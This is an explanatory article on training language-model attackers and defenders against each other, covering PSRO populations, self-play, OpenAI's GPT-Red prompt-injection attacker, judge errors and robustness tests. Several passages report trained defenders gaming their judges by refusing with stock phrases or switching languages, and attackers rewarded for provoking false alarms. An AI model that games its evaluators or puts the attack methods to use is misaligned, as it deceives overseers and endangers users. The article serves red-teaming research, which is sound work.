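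The training method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same objective and compares each attempt's reward $r$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat A$ more likely and the others less likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues compute $\hat A$ separately for each kind of reward and then add the results, because a reward with little variation would otherwise have little effect on the sum.

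They report that the trained attackers also work against models they never trained on. The defenders are competitive with earlier methods on safety and keep their general abilities. For comparison, they also tried attacking with models whose safety training had been removed. Those models did not automatically attack well, which suggests that finding a particular defender's weaknesses is a skill that takes training. The attacks became increasingly similar during training, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem.

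### A population with a meta-strategy

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, define the Red Teaming Game and solve it with a form of PSRO. They keep a population of attackers and a population of defenders, and each model has 3 billion parameters. Each iteration adds one attacker and one defender. A toxicity model acts as judge and supplies the results for the payoff table.

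They change the best response by adding a reward for variety:

$$\pi'=\arg\max_{\pi}\left[U(\pi,\sigma)+\tau f(\Pi\cup\{\pi\})\right]$$

$U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the new policy's payoff against the opposing mixture, $f$ measures how different the policies in the enlarged population $\Pi\cup\{\pi\}$ are from one another, and $\tau$ sets the weight given to $f$. A new attacker can therefore score higher by writing attacks unlike those of the existing attackers, even if its attacks succeed slightly less often.

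Each conversation lasts three rounds and begins with a prompt from a human-written dataset. A response takes about 20,000 conversations to train, so 15 iterations take about

$$15\times2\times20{,}000=600{,}000$$

conversations, not counting those needed for the payoff table. A baseline that trains one model against one fixed opponent takes about 20,000. Each policy in the population gets roughly as much training as a baseline model, but producing the whole population costs about 30 times as much.

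The human-written prompts succeeded 52% of the time against the original defender and 1% of the time against the final defenders. In the later rounds of a conversation, the final attackers still succeeded about 10% of the time against the final defenders. The attackers had also improved, with the final ones succeeding 70% of the time against the original defender, compared with 40% for the original attacker.

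The comparison with the baselines is a clear example of overfitting to one opponent. Positive scores mean that the judge found the defender's responses harmful:

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against that fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
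| Trained against the fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |

The attacker from the twelfth iteration also did well against larger models from other developers. In the third round, it succeeded in 56% of conversations with OpenChat-3.5, compared with 19% for the baseline attacker, and in 13% of conversations with Llama-2-70B, compared with 3%. The attacker from the fifth iteration was often no better than the baseline, so a test of only the early iterations would have shown little benefit.

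Ma and colleagues report that exploitability fell from 6.2 to 0.8, but they calculate it using only the best reply among mixtures of policies already in the population. The measure would therefore miss a weakness that only a new attacker could exploit. They also take a rise and fall in the variance of the payoffs as confirmation that the game is a spinning top and needs a population. This is weak evidence because the variance can also rise and fall in a fully transitive game as the two sides improve at different rates.

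They accept that safety training makes models somewhat less helpful. When the total number of rounds was the same, defenders trained on conversations of three to five rounds lost less helpfulness than those trained on conversations of one or two.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest successor so far. It trains one attacker against a varied group of defenders that learn at the same time, using as much compute as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacks are mostly prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that succeeds, and a defender must resist the attack and finish its original task. Using many defenders is meant to teach the attacker to probe each one for its particular weaknesses, instead of learning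 the quirks of one model.

GPT-Red trains against a population of defenders, but this is not PSRO as Ma and colleagues use it, because the defenders keep changing while the attacker trains. GPT-Red found working attacks against all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models and outperformed human testers on a set of tasks unlike those it had trained on. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call their most robust model yet against prompt injection, though they say robustness is "far from solved". OpenAI had used weaker versions of the attacker to train each production model since GPT-5.2, so attacker and defender training also alternated more slowly, from one release to the next.

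### Why self-play produced more varied attacks

Liu and colleagues report that self-play produced attacks 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. This seems to contradict the argument that self-play confines an agent to a narrow part of the game.

The 17.8% is the difference in attack variety between two trained attackers, measured by how similar each one's attacks are in meaning. Self-play raised the variety score by only about 4% over the untrained model, from 0.832 to 0.866. If both percentages use the same scale, the attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up about 12% less varied than the untrained model, and that decline accounts for most of the gap between the two attackers.

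Self-play also produced more varied tactics. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, surrounding the request with a detailed context. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, although five tactics still made up 99% of the attacks.

Liu and colleagues also cite perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, which was 24.74 for self-play attacks and 8.62 for the comparison. In their main text they attribute the lower figure to the attacker with the fixed defender, but in their appendix they attribute it to the untrained model. A model's own writing naturally has low perplexity when measured by that model, so this figure is weak evidence about the effect of self-play.

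An attacker facing a fixed defender can settle on one reliable attack, as the first KataGo adversary did with the passing trick. If the defender keeps learning, it blocks successful attacks as they appear, so the attacker has to find others.

"Self-play" also means something different here than it does in Go. In Go, both copies of the network try to win the same game in the same way, so if the network underrates a formation, both copies avoid it. Liu and colleagues' attacker and defender share a network but have opposed jobs, and the attacker looks for requests that the defender handles badly. The attacker learns from the judge's verdict on each attempt and doesn't have to predict that an attempt will work before trying it. The procedure is therefore closer to iterated adversarial training with very short rounds than to KataGo's self-play. The result supports training against an opponent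 that keeps adapting, and it doesn't conflict with Gleave's claim about Go.

Opposed roles are not enough to keep attacks varied, however:

| Training | Direct reward for variety? | Variety of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fixed defender | No | Fell steadily |
| Liu and colleagues, self-play with hidden reasoning | No | Highest of their three versions |
| Liu and colleagues, self-play without hidden reasoning | No | Lowest of their three versions |
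| Bullwinkel and colleagues, alternating | No | Collapsed |
| Ma and colleagues, population | Yes | Higher than against a fixed opponent |

Liu and colleagues credit the variety to the two sides adapting to each other, but their version without hidden reasoning did worse than the fixed defender, so the reasoning step seems to matter at least as much. Ma and colleagues changed the population and the direct reward for variety together, so their experiment cannot show which one helped.

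### When the judge is wrong

An attacker or a defender can benefit from the judge's mistakes, unlike a Go player, because the rules of Go always identify the winner. Ma and colleagues found that their toxicity model rated some ordinary political news headlines as highly harmful, while Perspective API, a widely used detector, did not flag them. When they trained a judge on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, it overfitted, and training with it was less stable and made the models' output more repetitive.

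Judge errors matter more as the defender improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If a share $h$ of responses is harmful, the share that earns the attacker a reward is

$$0.9h+0.02(1-h)$$

When half of the defender's responses are harmful, the attacker is rewarded for 46% of all responses, and about 2% of those rewards are mistakes. When 1% are harmful, it is rewarded for 2.9%, and more than two thirds of those rewards are mistakes. An attacker facing a good defender could therefore spend most of its training learning to provoke false alarms.

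The defender can exploit the judge as well. Ma and colleagues' defenders learned to open with a stock phrase about being an AI language model and then refuse, because the judge favoured such responses. When the researchers filtered out typical refusal phrases, the defenders found other ways to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because it could otherwise evade the judge by switching languages.

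Liu and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the training judge by training a model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scoring it with WildGuard. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the model trained with WildGuard. Other judges also scored some of the attacks on the finished models. This is good evidence that the gains aren't merely an adaptation to WildGuard, though it can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) argues against fixed standards of evaluation because they can lead the attacker away from the defender's weaknesses. According to *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), TriPlay-RL brings the judge into the training loop as a third model. That might correct some errors, but it doesn't settle what the judge should learn from.

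### Attackers trained after the defence

The nine-round Go experiment tested its final victim against adversaries trained after the victim was finished. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report such a test for language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure their defenders' robustness with standard collections of harmful prompts.

Liu and colleagues come closest, because they also ran three existing attack methods that adjust their prompts to the particular model:

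| Attack on Qwen2.5-14B | Success before training | Success after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, which plans over several turns | 76% | 66% |
| PAIR, which revises a prompt after each response | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by selection and mutation | 17.0% | 10.5% |

These methods search for a prompt that works, but the attacking model doesn't learn from one target request to the next. Even so, X-Teaming succeeded on about two thirds of the requests after self-play. Results looked safest on prompts written in advance. The same pattern appeared in Go, where the hardened victim beat the adversary it had trained against but not the next one.

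A stronger test would have been feasible. Liu and colleagues had already trained an attacker against a fixed defender as one of their baselines, and their experiments took only hours. They could have frozen the finished defender and trained several new attackers against it, rewarding variety so that none settled on a single tactic. Without that test, the experiments show that all three designs can make a model resist more of the attacks it is likely to meet, but they don't show how much work a determined attacker would need to find a new attack.
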